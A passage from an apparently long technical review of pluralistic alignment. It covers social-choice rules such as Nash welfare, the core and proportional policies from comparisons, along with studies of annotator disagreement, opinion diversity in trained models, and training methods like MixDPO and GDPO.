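Aziz and colleagues compare the Nash rule with a simpler method, the conditional utilitarian rule, which gives each voter's share to whichever of their approved options has the most approvals overall. In a slightly simplified version of one of their examples, five equal groups approve {A, B}, {A, C}, {B, D}, {C, D} and {D}. The simpler method, which splits ties evenly, gives A, B, C and D 20%, 10%, 10% and 60%. Splitting the probability of B and C equally between A and D would leave four groups as satisfied as before and raise the fifth from 60% to 70%. The Nash rule gives A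 40% and D 60%, and no change to that policy can help one group without hurting another.

### The core

Proportionality is easy to define for people who agree completely. If 30% of annotators approve the same responses, the model should give one of those responses at least 30% of the time. The core extends this idea to groups whose members agree only in part. A policy is in the core if no group could assign its proportional share of the probability to responses so that this share alone would make at least one member better off, and none worse off, than under the policy.

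In another example from Aziz and colleagues, four equal groups approve {A}, {A, B}, {B} and {C}. Suppose a policy gives A and B 35% each and C 30%. The first three groups have utilities of 0.35, 0.70 and 0.35. They make up three quarters of the population, and if they split three quarters of the probability equally between A and B, they would get 0.375, 0.75 and 0.375. All three would gain, so the policy is outside the core. The Nash rule gives A and B 37.5% each and C 25%.

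The Nash policy is always in the core, and the proof follows from the optimality condition. Averaging that condition over any other policy gives

Σ_i w_i U′_i / U_i ≤ 1,

where U′_i is what group i would get from the other policy. Now suppose a coalition with total share s could gain by spending its share on that policy. Then sU′_i would be at least U_i for each member and larger for at least one, so the members' terms alone would add up to more than (1/s) Σ w_i. Their shares w_i sum to s, so this total would exceed one, which the condition rules out.

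Random dictatorship fails this test in the compromise example, because the whole population could object and choose C. But it does protect a group whose members all have the same favourite.

Aziz and colleagues prove that when camps approve entirely separate responses, the Nash rule gives each camp its population share and divides that share as if the other camps didn't exist. If the 30% minority disagreed among themselves about how to word B, A would still get 70%.

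### Honesty, efficiency and fair shares

Gibbard's theorem doesn't cover approvals, because it requires rankings without ties. But *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (Brandl, 2015) shows that random dictatorship can't be extended to voters with ties without losing either efficiency or strategy-proofness. For approvals, Aziz and colleagues build on a result by Bogomolnaia, Moulin and Stong that no rule can be efficient, be strategy-proof and guarantee each of n voters an approved option at least 1/n of the time.

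| Rule for approvals | Efficient | Strategy-proof | Group size counts proportionally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the most approved response | yes | yes | no |
| Help the worst-off person first | yes | no | no |
| Conditional utilitarian | no | yes | yes |
| Nash welfare | yes | no | yes |

Helping the worst-off first gives two opposed camps half the probability each, even if one has 99% of the people.

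In the compromise example, the 30% group could exploit the Nash rule by misreporting its graded utilities. If it claimed to value C at only 0.2, the rule would give C 87.5% and B 12.5%. The group's true utility would rise from 0.90 to about 0.91, while the majority's would fall to 0.79. If the group claimed that C was worthless, the rule would return to the 70/30 lottery, leaving the group with 0.3. The lie gains little and could backfire badly, so it may not be a serious threat in practice. With approvals alone, the rule fails even a weaker honesty condition. Aziz and colleagues prove this with a constructed example of 860 voters and also report a computer-generated one with 36.

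Proportionality also reduces total satisfaction. Aziz and colleagues simulated votes with 3 to 20 voters, 3 to 20 options and random approvals. The Nash rule achieved 88% to 98% of the highest possible total on average, depending on the numbers of voters and options. Real opinions aren't random, so these figures are weak evidence about annotators.

For people who want a particular mix of answers, the literature on budgets offers a better combination of properties. Cembrano and colleagues' impossibility result applies to voters who judge a budget by its total absolute difference from their ideal. *Optimal Budget Aggregation with Star-Shaped Preference Domains* (2024) considers voters with Leontief utilities, who judge a budget by the project that receives the smallest fraction of its ideal funding. For them, the Nash rule is efficient, in the core and strategy-proof even against groups that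 coordinate their lies. It is also the only continuous rule that has this group strategy-proofness and satisfies a weak version of the core.

Suppose 70% of such people want the model to answer A 60% of the time, and 30% want it always to answer B. The linear pool gives A 42%, which the majority could raise to 70% by claiming to want only A. The Nash rule gives A exactly 60%, so the majority gains nothing by exaggerating. But under Leontief utilities, someone who wanted an answer just 1% of the time would count a model that never gave it as a total failure.

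### Proportional shares from comparisons

So far, developers have needed to know people's favourites, approvals or ideal mixes, but preference training usually provides only anonymous comparisons. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ask in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* how close a policy can get to proportional shares with that data alone.

They assume each annotator has a complete ranking, and write w_k for the share of annotators whose favourite is response y_k. Their proportionality axiom, population-proportional alignment, requires

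π(y_k) / w_k ≥ α

for every response that is somebody's favourite, where α is above zero and may depend on the population. At α = 1 the policy matches the shares exactly, and at α = 0.5 each group's favourite gets at least half its share. A second axiom limits manipulation. If the annotators who like y_k best misreport their rankings, the probability of y_k must stay at or below γ₁w_k + γ₂, where γ₁ is positive and γ₁ + γ₂ = 1. A group could then take all the probability only if it were the whole population.

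Reward training without a penalty fails both axioms. If 30% of a population rank three responses 1, 2, 3, 45% rank them 2, 1, 3, and 25% rank them 3, 1, 2, then response 1 has the highest Borda score and gets all the probability. If the 45% group pretends to rank response 1 last, response 2 gets all the probability instead. Nash learning, which finds a maximal lottery, also fails both axioms. In one of Kim and colleagues' examples, a group with a third of the population can push its favourite's probability close to 100%.

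Random dictatorship satisfies both axioms perfectly, but it needs the shares of first choices, which anonymous comparisons don't reveal. Kim and colleagues give two populations that produce identical results on every pair:

| Population | Rankings | Shares whose favourite is 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| First | a third each: 1, 2, 3; 2, 1, 3; 3, 1, 2 | 33%, 33%, 33% |
| Second | two thirds: 1, 2, 3; one third: 3, 2, 1 | 67%, 0%, 33% |

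In both, two thirds prefer 1 to 2, two thirds prefer 1 to 3, and two thirds prefer 2 to 3. *Randomized collective choices based on a fractional tournament* (Sprumont, 2025) finds that this ambiguity is typical but disappears for some restricted kinds of preferences. Suppose, for example, that answers run from gentle to blunt and each person likes answers less the further they are from their ideal in either direction. Then anyone who prefers the gentle or the blunt answer to the middle one must like that answer best. If 40% prefer gentle to middle and 75% prefer middle to blunt, the shares who like gentle, middle and blunt best must be 40%, 35% and 25%.

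Kim and colleagues don't assume any such structure. They use an upper bound instead. Everyone whose favourite is y prefers y to each alternative, so the share who like y best can't exceed its worst win rate,

u(y) = min_z P(y, z).

Their policy makes each response's probability proportional to this bound:

π(y) = u(y) / Σ_z u(z).

Since w_k is at most u(y_k), the ratio π(y_k)/w_k is at least 1/Σu. In the ambiguous example, the bounds are 2/3, 1/3 and 1/3, which sum to 4/3, so the policy is 50%, 25% and 25%. For either population, each group's favourite gets at least three quarters of that group's share.

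When the bounds add up to one, as they always do with two responses, the policy matches the shares exactly. In the 60/40 example, the bounds are 0.6, 0.4 and 0, so this rule returns 60% for A and 40% for B. The reward model ranked B first in that example, and preference matching gave A only 38%.

Manipulation also has less effect. When the 45% group in the Borda example lies, its favourite rises from 36% to 45%, the group's true share. In general, a group with share w can't push its favourite above (1 + w)/2. This worst-case guarantee is weak for small groups, since it allows a 10% group's favourite to reach 55%. Kim and colleagues also prove a tighter bound, u/(u + 1 − w), where u is the favourite's worst win rate. It keeps the favourite at or below one half whenever u and w are both at most one half.

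No method based only on comparisons can guarantee an α above 2/M for every population, where M is the number of responses. If annotators split evenly on every pair, the data give no reason to favour any response, so the safest policy is uniform. But one response might be the favourite of half the annotators and the last choice of the other half. Its probability would be 1/M, which is 2/M times its supporters' share of 1/2.

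Rewordings are a more practical problem. Suppose 70% of annotators prefer A to any version of B, and the other 30% prefer any version of B to A. With one version of B, the rule gives A 70% of the probability. With ten equally popular versions, each has a worst win rate of 30%, and together they get 81% of the probability while A gets 19%. To prevent this, developers would have to group responses by meaning before applying the rule. Random dictatorship wouldn't have this problem, since the ten versions would divide the same 30% of first choices.

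### Proportionality or the Condorcet winner

A rule can't satisfy the proportionality axiom and also always choose the Condorcet winner. Kim and colleagues prove this with only two responses. Suppose 51% prefer A and 49% prefer B. A rule that always chooses the Condorcet winner gives B zero probability, so B's ratio is 0/0.49, which is below any positive α.

Developers can still choose a point in between. Kim and colleagues add a sharpness parameter κ (they call it β), with

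π(y) ∝ u(y) exp(κ u(y)).

At κ = 0 this is the proportional rule. As κ grows, the response with the highest bound receives all the probability in the limit. If there is a Condorcet winner, it is that response, because its bound is above one half and every other response's bound is below.

They tested the trade-off on rankings of 20 films by 1,297 people in the MovieLens dataset, sampling 100,000 comparisons in each of 50 runs. They measured α and the policy's win rate against a film picked at random:

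| Method | Win rate | α |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional rule, κ = 0 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| Proportional rule, large κ | 0.78 | 0 |
| Reward training | 0.78 | 0 |
| Nash learning | 0.77 | 0 |

At κ = 0, even the worst-served group's favourite film got about half its proportional share, while the bounds alone guaranteed only about a quarter. The lower win rate isn't necessarily a defect, because a policy can raise its win rate by concentrating on widely preferred films, and proportionality rules that out.

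The language-model tests were less convincing. Kim and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small model, on questions about favourite colours with 1,000 simulated annotators, and on 52,000 general prompts with two simulated groups in an 80/20 split. In one version of the general prompts the groups wanted answers for a schoolchild or for a PhD student, and in the other they wanted a friendly or an unfriendly style. Win rates here are against the original model:

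| Test | Proportional rule, κ = 0: win rate, α | κ = 1: win rate, α | DPO: win rate, α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | 0.62, 0.088 | 0.84, 0.0003 | 0.86, 0.000 |
| Expertise | 0.76, 0.143 | 0.76, 0.127 | 0.77, 0.132 |
| Style | 0.84, 0.501 | 0.85, 0.364 | 0.85, 0.379 |

The colour test shows the expected trade-off, but even the proportional rule gave the worst-served colour less than a tenth of its share. The improvement over DPO on expertise is too small to mean much. The style result is better. If the minority was the worst-served group, an α of 0.5 means its kind of answer appeared about 10% of the time instead of 20%.

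With two kinds of answer, the rule should in theory reach an α of 1, so most of the shortfall must come from estimating the bounds, training the model or measuring the result. Kim and colleagues attribute part of it to measurement, because another language model, GPT-4.1, had to classify each answer. The direction of the divergence is unlikely to explain the shortfall. Their final training step uses reverse KL to fit the policy to the proportional target, but a policy that could match that target exactly would keep every group's share under either direction.

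## Whose views trained models reflect

Most disagreements between annotators concern style or an unclear prompt. For *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) obtained the individual labels behind two datasets of human comparisons. In MultiPref, four annotators judged each of about 10,000 pairs of responses. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators scored both responses in each of about 12,000 pairs. The researchers called a pair divided if annotators disagreed about which response was better and at least one had more than a slight preference. In MultiPref, 39% of pairs were divided, compared with 24% in HelpSteer2.

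To find the causes, the researchers read samples of the divided pairs:

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, for example in poems | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Which of two refusals is better | 20% | 0% |
| Whether to refuse | 5% | 4% |
| Whether the model can do the task | 4% | 4% |
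| Factual errors and broken output | 14% | 24% |

The columns add up to more than 100% because a pair can have several causes. In one pair, the prompt told the model to pretend to be a database server. One response described what such a server does and the other acted like one, and both are fair readings of the request. Dissent is most likely to be a mistake in the cases attributed to errors, which are a minority. Classifying the causes also takes judgment, and the three researchers who did it agreed only moderately.

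### How reward models score a divided pair

Zhang, Wang and colleagues then trained reward models on each dataset and tested them on 500 pairs that they had held back. One of these models predicts a response's score on HelpSteer2's five-point scale. After training on one combined score per response, it predicted these average gaps between the two responses in a pair:

| What annotators thought | Predicted gap |
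|---|---|
| They agreed that one response was better | 1.57 |
| Most called it a tie | 0.86 |
| They were divided | 1.22 |
| They were divided, with strong preferences on both sides | 1.34 |

When annotators had strong and opposite preferences, the reward model scored the two responses almost as far apart as when annotators agreed. Training on every annotator's score made the gaps smaller overall, but they were still similar whether annotators agreed or disagreed.

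In theory, a reward model fitted to vote percentages gives two responses closer scores when the vote between them is closer. In practice, each pair has only a few labels and the prompts at test time are new, so the model has to predict from the text alone which responses will divide people.

Hard optimisation magnifies the errors. On MultiPref pairs that most annotators called a tie, a Bradley–Terry model trained on combined labels still gave one response an average 66% chance of winning. That corresponds to a score gap of about 0.66, which multiplies that response's odds by about 760 at β = 0.1.

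A reward model that predicts a distribution of scores was noticeably better at telling pairs that annotators disagreed on from pairs they agreed on. Siththaranjan and colleagues used a similar approach for jailbreaks.

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, found a related weakness with many more labels per item. They collected 25 judgments on each of 750 responses and 500 pairs, or 31,250 in total. The scores of six leading reward models tracked average human ratings less closely where annotators disagreed most and where they rated the responses about equally. Part of this drop is probably statistical, because ratings that are close together leave little variation for any score to match. Neither team trained a policy on the scores, so these results can't show how the KL penalty affects a minority's views.

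### Three kinds of pluralism

Whether a finished model reflects a divided population depends on what "reflect" means. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, distinguish three kinds of pluralism:

- A model has distributional pluralism if it gives each answer as often as a chosen population does.
- It has Overton pluralism if its response covers every reasonable answer, meaning every answer that has some inconclusive evidence behind it or that a significant part of the population accepts. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of policies that the public considers acceptable.
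- It has steerable pluralism if it faithfully adopts a particular perspective on request.

Overton pluralism and distributional pluralism can conflict. In the earlier example of a disputed law, a model that always gives the balanced answer, C, may satisfy Overton pluralism, but it is far from distributional pluralism if only 18% of people would answer C. The logarithmic pool doubled C's probability in that example, which is an improvement by the Overton standard but a loss by the distributional one.

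Distributional pluralism also requires choosing a population. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026), a survey of 70 works, shows how an overall match can hide errors about groups. Suppose two equally large groups choose an option 80% and 20% of the time. If a model reverses the two figures when asked to answer as a member of each group, its average is still correct at 50%.

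### Opinion surveys before and after training

The first evidence on distributional pluralism came from opinion polls. In 2023, Santurkar and colleagues put questions from Pew Research Center surveys to two families of language models and found that the versions with alignment training matched the US public less well than those without it. The same year, Durmus and colleagues used surveys from many countries and found that alignment-trained models put most of their probability on a few options on questions where people's answers were spread out. They tested only alignment-trained models, so they couldn't tell whether the training had caused this.

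Sorensen and colleagues extended the comparison. They measured the Jensen–Shannon distance between each model's answers and people's answers to multiple-choice questions. This distance is zero for identical distributions and is the same in both orders. Some questions came from the international surveys and others from a personality questionnaire with 120 items. The table gives the distance before and after training:

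| Model | Japanese opinion | US opinion | Personality |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, trained into Alpaca | 0.40 → 0.45 | 0.38 → 0.41 | 0.22 → 0.32 |
| LLaMA, trained into Tulu | 0.40 → 0.54 | 0.38 → 0.52 | 0.22 → 0.48 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 0.47 → 0.57 | 0.43 → 0.56 | 0.37 → 0.51 |
| Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | 0.40 → 0.55 | 0.37 → 0.53 | 0.42 → 0.46 |
| GPT-3 | 0.42 → 0.43 | 0.40 → 0.42 | 0.60 → 0.44 |

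The distance rose in 14 of the 15 comparisons, all except GPT-3 on personality. The researchers advise caution about all the GPT-3 figures because they couldn't confirm that the "before" model was the starting point for the "after" model. The two countries' answers were 0.26 apart, and every model was further than that from each country, even before training.

The first two rows, Alpaca and Tulu, are especially relevant to the choice of divergence because neither model went through preference training. Their developers fine-tuned LLaMA on example answers, many of them written by other language models. This fine-tuning is a forward KL fit, yet the distance still rose. That isn't surprising, because the models were fit to the examples, which were not a sample of Japanese or American opinion.

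### Rival causes of lost minority views

None of these before-and-after comparisons can isolate the divergence. Training changed the data, the objective and the style of answering at the same time, and several other things can remove a minority's view:

| Rival cause | How the view disappears |
|---|---|
| Recruitment | Few of the annotators hold it |
| Candidate responses | Annotators never see a response that expresses it |
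| Filtering | Developers discard pairs on which annotators disagree |
| Majority labels | The data record only the winning side |
| Reference model | The model rarely gave the view before preference training |
| Weak penalty | Hard optimisation turns a small lead into near certainty |
| Prompting and sampling | The wording of the prompt, or a low temperature, makes it rarer |

Filtering is easy to overlook because it happens before publication. HelpSteer2's developers left out pairs with high disagreement, so the public version has about 10,000 pairs, while the full set that Zhang, Wang and colleagues analysed has about 12,000.

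To isolate the effect of the divergence's direction, researchers would have to start from one reference model, use the same labels and a comparable penalty strength, and change only the direction. A survey of finished models can't isolate this effect, because companies use different reference models, labels and penalty strengths, and usually publish few of the details.

### Values in five countries

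The largest recent comparison is *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025). The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or help with writing, and chose the best of four responses. Three expressed different values, and the fourth was the ordinary output of Llama 3.3.

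The analysis used two scales derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from "survival" values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values.

The researchers then had 21 language models answer the same prompts freely, and GPT-4o classified the values in the answers. People were spread across both scales, with the average near the middle. In English, all 21 models scored almost entirely on the secular and self-expressive side. On at least one scale, 59% of people scored lower than every model, meaning they were more traditional or more concerned with security. This pattern was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some models shifted towards traditional and survival values in Hindi.

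The comparison probably exaggerates how varied people are. About 70% of the prompts concerned the two scales, so a typical person answered around 14 such prompts, or seven per scale if the prompts divided evenly. Scores based on seven choices are noisy: even if everyone picked at random among the three value-laden responses, their scores would have a standard deviation of about 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each model's score is less noisy because it averaged three times as many prompts. But noise can't explain why the models' scores fall to one side of the average person's.

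Zhang, Milli and colleagues trace part of the problem to the candidate responses. Some people who write to a chatbot about a bereavement would like an answer that draws on their faith, but annotators can't choose one if the model never offers it. When the researchers sampled four responses from a model in the usual way, the set contained a response with traditional values only 15% of the time and one with survival values 30% of the time. Raising the temperature didn't reliably help. When they instead asked one model to write "four responses that represent diverse values", the figures rose to 60% and 53%.

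The researchers also tried to teach models each of the four values by prompting, supervised training, DPO and GRPO. All four methods worked poorly when the candidate responses came from ordinary sampling, even from 21 different models, and all four improved when the candidates were more varied. The improvement therefore came with both directions of KL, forward in supervised training and reverse in DPO's penalty. This is good evidence that candidate responses matter. It doesn't measure the effect of the divergence, because the methods differ in many other ways and the experiment tested whether a model could learn one value at a time, not whether it could keep several in proportion.

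Community Alignment, a public dataset built with varied candidate responses, contains 233,319 comparisons from the same five countries. At least ten annotators gave their preference on each of more than 2,500 sets of responses, which allows a rough estimate of how opinion divides.

### How much answers vary

Other researchers measure how similar a model's answers are, regardless of the values they express. Jiang and colleagues collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests, such as "Write a metaphor about time". They converted every answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and compared the lists. Identical answers score 1 on this measure, and answers to unrelated prompts usually score between 0.1 and 0.2. The average similarity between one model's answers to the same request exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were nearly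 as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that unrelated prompts are a poor baseline because any two sensible answers to the same question will have a lot in common. They reanalysed answers from 43 of the original study's models and picked out pairs that answered the same prompt with different ideas, such as one answer comparing time to a river and another comparing it to a thief. These pairs typically had a similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. In the original study, 61% of same-prompt pairs exceeded 0.8, even with a sampling method intended to increase variety. So answers do repeat the same ideas, but the original baseline made the effect look larger than it is.

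Even in the critics' own data, the models' answers concentrate heavily on one idea. Of the metaphors for time written by 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, 80% included a river, compared with 90% of those from the original models. The rest included many rarer comparisons. A weak penalty could produce this pattern by favouring the most popular answer, but so could faithful imitation of people, who have compared time to a river since antiquity. Neither team has a human baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect one, but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

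Jiang and colleagues don't settle on a cause, but they list training data, alignment and contamination among the possibilities. Prompting clearly has some effect. When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the request to discourage clichés or obvious choices, the most common idea's share of the answers they could classify fell from 48% to about 35%, but the number of distinct ideas didn't rise significantly.

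Yang, Wenger and So (2026), in *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, do have a human baseline. They split a collection of human responses into two equal samples and asked how much of the first sample the second one covers. A response counts as covered if at least one response in the other sample is close to it in meaning. They then replaced the second sample with the same number of responses from a model. The table gives averages for five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters:

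| Task | People | Models, temperature 0.3 | Models, temperature 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking of uses for common objects | 89% | 21% | 50% |
| Naming unrelated words | 89% | 22% | 55% |
| Writing Harry Potter fan fiction | 89% | 40% | 53% |

The models did worst, relative to people, on unusual responses. In the fan fiction, they more often missed passages with characters from outside the Harry Potter books or with fragmentary prose. Raising the temperature more than doubled coverage on the first two tasks without changing the weights, so sampling settings explain a large part of the loss at low temperature. The rest could come from any stage of training, because the researchers tested only fully trained models. Coverage is also a poor measure of proportions, since one matching response is enough to cover an idea, however common it is among people.

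*Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) reports that models covered more of the topics in human book reviews when prompted to write as different personas than when sampled at a higher temperature. Gemini 2.5 reached 98% with personas, while GPT-4 reached at most 63%. All the models covered far fewer of the reviews' broader perspectives.

### Several views in one answer

Some of the lost variety may reappear inside longer answers. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, compared three versions of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. One was the base model, one was the base model with three example questions and answers in its prompt, and one was the chat model after supervised and preference training. Each version answered every question five times, and the researchers measured what share of words the answers had in common:

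| Version | Overlap on 434 controversial yes/no questions | Overlap on 50 open-ended questions |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Base model with examples | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Chat model | 0.36 | 0.34 |

The chat model's answers were more alike but much longer, and GPT-4 judged that they included most of the useful information spread across the base model's answers. The information they left out was mostly unhelpful. On the controversial questions, the base model usually answered yes or no, while the chat model more often presented both sides. Lake and colleagues describe this as a shift from distributional to Overton pluralism.

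Prompting alone accounts for about a third of the increase in overlap on the yes/no questions and more than half on the open-ended ones. No divergence can explain that part, because prompting doesn't change the model's weights. The remaining increase could come from either stage of training. The claim that little of value disappeared also depends on ratings from GPT-4, which was itself trained on preferences and may rate familiar kinds of answer as more helpful.

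An answer that presents both sides may still leave out many views. To measure this, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, recruited a sample of 1,208 people that matched the US population on age, gender, ethnicity and political party. Each person wrote a short opinion on three of 60 contested questions, voted on other people's opinions, and rated how well answers from eight models represented their own view. The researchers used the votes to sort people into groups with similar views. They counted a group's view as covered by an answer if the group rated that answer at least 4 out of 5 on average.

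The models covered between 35% and 41% of the views on average. An answer that represented just one view per question would have covered 17%. Together, the eight models covered only 69%. In *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) also found that weighted combinations of models matched the preferences of demographic groups on the Pew questions better as the number of models grew, though some groups remained harder to match.

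Poole-Dayan and colleagues scored the eight models on the views they covered, weighting each view by the number of people who held it. A model that always covered only the largest group's view would score 52%. Seven of the eight scored less, so they often failed to satisfy even the largest group. The researchers suggest that large groups may give noisier ratings, which makes an average rating of 4 harder to reach. Still, the result fits poorly with the idea that preference training simply makes models adopt the majority's view on every question.

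The study also compared coverage with an earlier measure of political slant. On the 15 questions and seven models common to both, models that covered more views tended to seem more slanted. Seven models are too few to establish a trend, but a bland, centrist answer could plausibly seem neutral while leaving many people unrepresented. The study can't isolate the effect of the divergence, because its eight models come from different companies and it includes no versions of them from before preference training.

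What a user says can also narrow a model's answer. In *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*, Mundada, Surana and colleagues (2026) split the comments in about 1,200 Reddit discussions into separate opinions and checked which of them a model's answer covered. Models covered fewer opinions when the user had revealed a belief. The researchers acknowledge that Reddit's users don't represent the public, but the study compares the same model's answers to two prompts. Training may have taught the model to agree with users, but the difference between the two answers comes from the prompt.

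## What changes when the training rule changes

Experiments that change the training procedure show more about why a view disappears than surveys of finished models do. But most of these experiments change several things at once, and few researchers ask the annotators what they think of the result.

### Keeping or discarding disagreement in the labels

The largest of these experiments changes how developers collect and combine ratings. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five responses to gender-related prompts on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness, for a total of 27,375 ratings on a five-point scale. About three people rated each response, and their ratings differed 85% of the time. The researchers fine-tuned seven models, with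 1 to 14 billion parameters, on different versions of the data. GPT-4o-mini then scored the models' answers.

The table shows how much DPO training on the toxicity ratings lowered the average toxicity score:

| Part varied | Version | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement | keep every rating | −0.242 |
| | average the ratings | −0.229 |
| | majority vote | −0.158 |
| | keep one person's rating | −0.146 |
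| | keep only unanimous ratings | −0.039 |
| Scale | five points | −0.242 |
| | three points | −0.225 |
| | two points | −0.198 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that dissenting ratings carry information about safety that a majority vote discards. The amount of data could also explain part of the pattern. Keeping every rating gives a model about three times as many ratings as keeping one per response, and requiring unanimity removes about 85% of the responses. But averaging also leaves one label per response, and it works nearly as well as keeping every rating. An average retains some dissent. If two people give a response 1 for toxicity and a third gives it 5, the majority label is 1 and the rounded average is 2.

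Who gave the ratings mattered less than how they were combined. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than models trained on men's, while the gap between keeping every rating and taking a majority vote was 0.084. Models trained on ratings from liberal or White participants scored nearly 0.05 higher on emotional awareness than models trained on ratings from conservative or Black participants, respectively. In the original ratings, conservative and Black participants had found the same responses more emotionally aware than liberal and White participants had, so training on stricter ratings may have raised the models' scores more.

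These scores reflect a single judge's standard of emotional awareness, though the judge agreed with human experts 85% of the time. The experiment shows that the choice of raters changes a model's behaviour, but it doesn't show which group was happier with the outcome, because the participants didn't rate the trained models.

In a comparison of two training methods on toxicity and emotional awareness together, DPO lowered toxicity by 0.159 and GRPO by 0.020. This gap is little evidence about the direction of the KL penalty, because the methods differ in other ways too. DPO assumes a reverse KL penalty and GRPO's usual code in effect applies a forward one, but DPO also learns from a fixed set of pairs, while GRPO generates new responses and rescales their scores.

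### Several reward models, or several strengths of preference

A single reward model has to rank every pair of responses one way. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) replaces it with a small set of weighted reward models. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses A and B, the total weight of the reward models that rank A higher equals the share of annotators who prefer A. The error is the average squared difference between that weight and that share. When annotators split 70/30 on a pair, a single reward model is off by at least 0.3, so its squared error on that pair is at least 0.09.

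A fairly small set of rewards can come close to calibration. Suppose we draw k annotators at random and weight their rewards equally. If a share P of the population prefers A, the share among the k has variance P(1 − P)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). At least one set of k rewards must do as well as this average, so 25 rewards can bring the squared error down to 0.01, a typical miss of ten percentage points. Finding a perfectly calibrated set is NP-hard even when every win rate is given, meaning that no efficient method is known or expected. Halpern and colleagues therefore add one reward model at a time, fitting each to the error left by the earlier ones.

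The experiments used four datasets, three with human judgments and one with scores from other models. Sets of two to four reward models often had noticeably lower error than the best possible single ranking. A single Bradley–Terry model could also predict a 70% win rate for A, but optimising hard against it would produce a policy that almost always answers A. With several reward models, developers can train one policy for each and pick a policy at random for each question. This would be random dictatorship if each annotator had their own reward model.

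Squared error penalizes leaving out a small minority only slightly. Halpern and colleagues prove that developers can remove extreme reward models from a calibrated set with little increase in error, which they see as protection against views that most people would reject. But suppose 10% of annotators disagree with everyone else on every pair. Their reward model disagrees with a random annotator 90% of the time, compared with 10% for the majority's, so it can count as extreme. Removing it adds only 0.1² = 0.01 to the error.

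*MixDPO* (Imai, Heydari and colleagues, 2026) keeps a single policy and changes the formula that connects it to annotators' choices. Ordinary DPO predicts that annotators choose A over B with probability σ(βΔ), where Δ is the difference between log(π/π_ref) for A and for B. MixDPO lets β vary from one comparison to the next, with larger values representing stronger preferences. Training fits the distribution of β along with the policy, and the predicted probability is the average of σ(βΔ) over that distribution.

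Letting β vary between comparisons doesn't help a minority that wants a different answer. Every β is positive, so the average of σ(βΔ) is above one half only when Δ is positive, and a policy that matches a 70/30 vote must still move towards the majority's response, A. It moves further than under DPO with the same average β, because σ flattens as its argument grows. If β is always 0.1, matching the vote multiplies A's odds by about 4,800. If β is 0.05 for half the comparisons and 0.15 for the rest, it multiplies them by about 7,100. Imai and colleagues acknowledge that their model covers how strongly people respond to a shared idea of quality, not disagreement about what quality is.

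The experiments nevertheless show some gains. A judge model, GPT-4 Turbo, compared answers from the trained versions of Pythia-2.8B with answers from the same model after supervised training only. The two MixDPO columns use different families of distributions for β:

| Dataset | DPO win rate | MixDPO, log-normal | MixDPO, gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 51% | 60% | 62% |
| Community Alignment, English part | 36% | 41% | 48% |
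| Anthropic HH | 69% | 72% | 58% |

PRISM contains judgments from more than 1,500 people, along with their age, gender, education and employment. On PRISM, MixDPO widened the average gap in log probability between the responses people chose and those they rejected. The gap widened across all four characteristics, and an average that counts every subgroup equally also rose. That average keeps large groups from dominating, but it can rise while the worst-served group does worse.

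### Fitting the distribution of opinions

Developers can also separate the choice of opinion from the quality of the writing. *No Preference Left Behind* (Yao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) introduced group distributional preference optimisation (GDPO), in which the model first states an opinion and then writes a response that expresses it. One part of the loss fits the stated opinions to the proportions in a survey. The other part is ordinary DPO, but it compares responses with the opinion held fixed, so someone who approves of a policy and someone who disapproves of it no longer give opposite labels for the same input.

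The first part uses both directions of KL. One term is reverse KL, which puts the model's distribution first, and the other is the log-likelihood of sampled opinions, which amounts to forward KL. The model chooses among only six opinion labels, so it can match the survey exactly, and both terms are smallest when it does.

Yao and colleagues tested GDPO on questions from an international opinion survey, which GPT-3.5 had rewritten as short dialogues. They trained a separate model for each country and measured the Jensen–Shannon distance between its opinions and the survey's. These are the results for Pythia-2.8B:

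| Country | Supervised training | DPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.122 | 0.352 | 0.068 |
| Pakistan | 0.126 | 0.328 | 0.083 |
| South Africa | 0.137 | 0.386 | 0.087 |

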